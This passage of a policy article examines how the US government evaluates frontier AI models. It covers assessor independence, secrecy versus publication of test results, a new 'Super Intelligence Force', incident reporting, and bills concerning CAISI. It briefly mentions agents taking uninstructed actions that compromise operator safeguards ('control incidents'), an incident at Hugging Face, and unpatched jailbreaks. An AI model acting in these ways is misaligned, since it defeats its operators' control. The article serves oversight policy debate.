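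This would be a clear improvement, but the assessors would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also pays these centres and would choose the assessors. One of the Department of Energy's laboratories would be a better choice for at least one assessor. The assessors should also examine the benchmark itself, because a second team that only reruns a faulty test will get the same wrong answer.

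Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. The order contains no such criteria. Early access can be very valuable to a bank or a power company, and without published criteria, a company that officials leave out can't tell whether it didn't qualify or they just didn't like it.

### Secrecy and misuse

Some test results are worth keeping secret, as are the test questions. If a laboratory publishes details of a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed, criminals can use it. A report that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into power networks can also help foreign spies choose which company to steal from.

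The Pentagon's newer reason for removing its weapons reports was that adversaries could use AI to combine them into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, since a report that is harmless alone may become sensitive when combined with 300 others. But it is a weak reason for removing old reports that other governments have had years to copy.

Withholding results from defenders has drawbacks too. Attackers can learn what a released model can do by trying it. A hospital's two-person security team doesn't have time for that, so it gains more than an attacker does from a public score. Publication also lets outsiders find errors. Readers know to discount UK AISI's Zero Energy results a little because the institute explained what was wrong with the range.

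Much of the conflict disappears if we stop treating a report as a single thing to publish or withhold. Scale AI, for example, told FedScoop how models did on DualChem but kept the questions private. A laboratory could follow a few rules of this kind:

- publish scores for released models, with the model's name, the tools it had and the margin of error;
- keep the tasks private for as long as they are in use;
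- describe a flaw once the developer has repaired it, or after 90 days, a deadline that many software security researchers already use;
- give everything else to members of Congress with the necessary clearances.

The 90-day deadline needs exceptions because some flaws in open-weight models can't be fixed. But under rules like these, officials would have to justify each omission, and CAISI couldn't withhold a report just because it embarrassed an American company.

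An American ban on publication also keeps less secret than it seems to, as long as UK AISI tests the same models and publishes the results. The White House's demand to test new models first might delay those results, but would stop them only if the companies refused to give UK AISI any access.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a new group to coordinate the government's work on AI, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to the Hindustan Times, its reported charter names three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. The article names nobody from CAISI.

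The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement, but it could be due some weeks later if the period began when Trump formally established the force. The report should cover risks to banks, energy, water and other services; standards for advanced models; civil liberties; and the possible harm from too much regulation.

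The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would help any tester. In practices published in October, CAISI and its partners already advise companies to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov, but companies can ignore the advice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Congress could base a reporting law on that definition. It would cover what happened at Hugging Face but not an ordinary theft of a model's weights, so the law would need a second definition for that.

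Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security question, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Representative Trahan said the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission manage risk. Unlike CAISI, both of those agencies have legal powers they can use when dialogue fails.

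Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, is the bill most likely to give CAISI a legal basis. It would write the centre's present duties into law and order a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should move out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State, because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. Moving the centre to War or Energy would create a different conflict, since War is a large customer of the companies whose models the centre would test, and Energy has supercomputing agreements with some of them.

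The draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing job to a new under secretary instead. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the force's report is due about a month into the next Congress, which will be Democratic. Members could still write the recommendations into any bills they reintroduce, but Trump would have to sign those bills.
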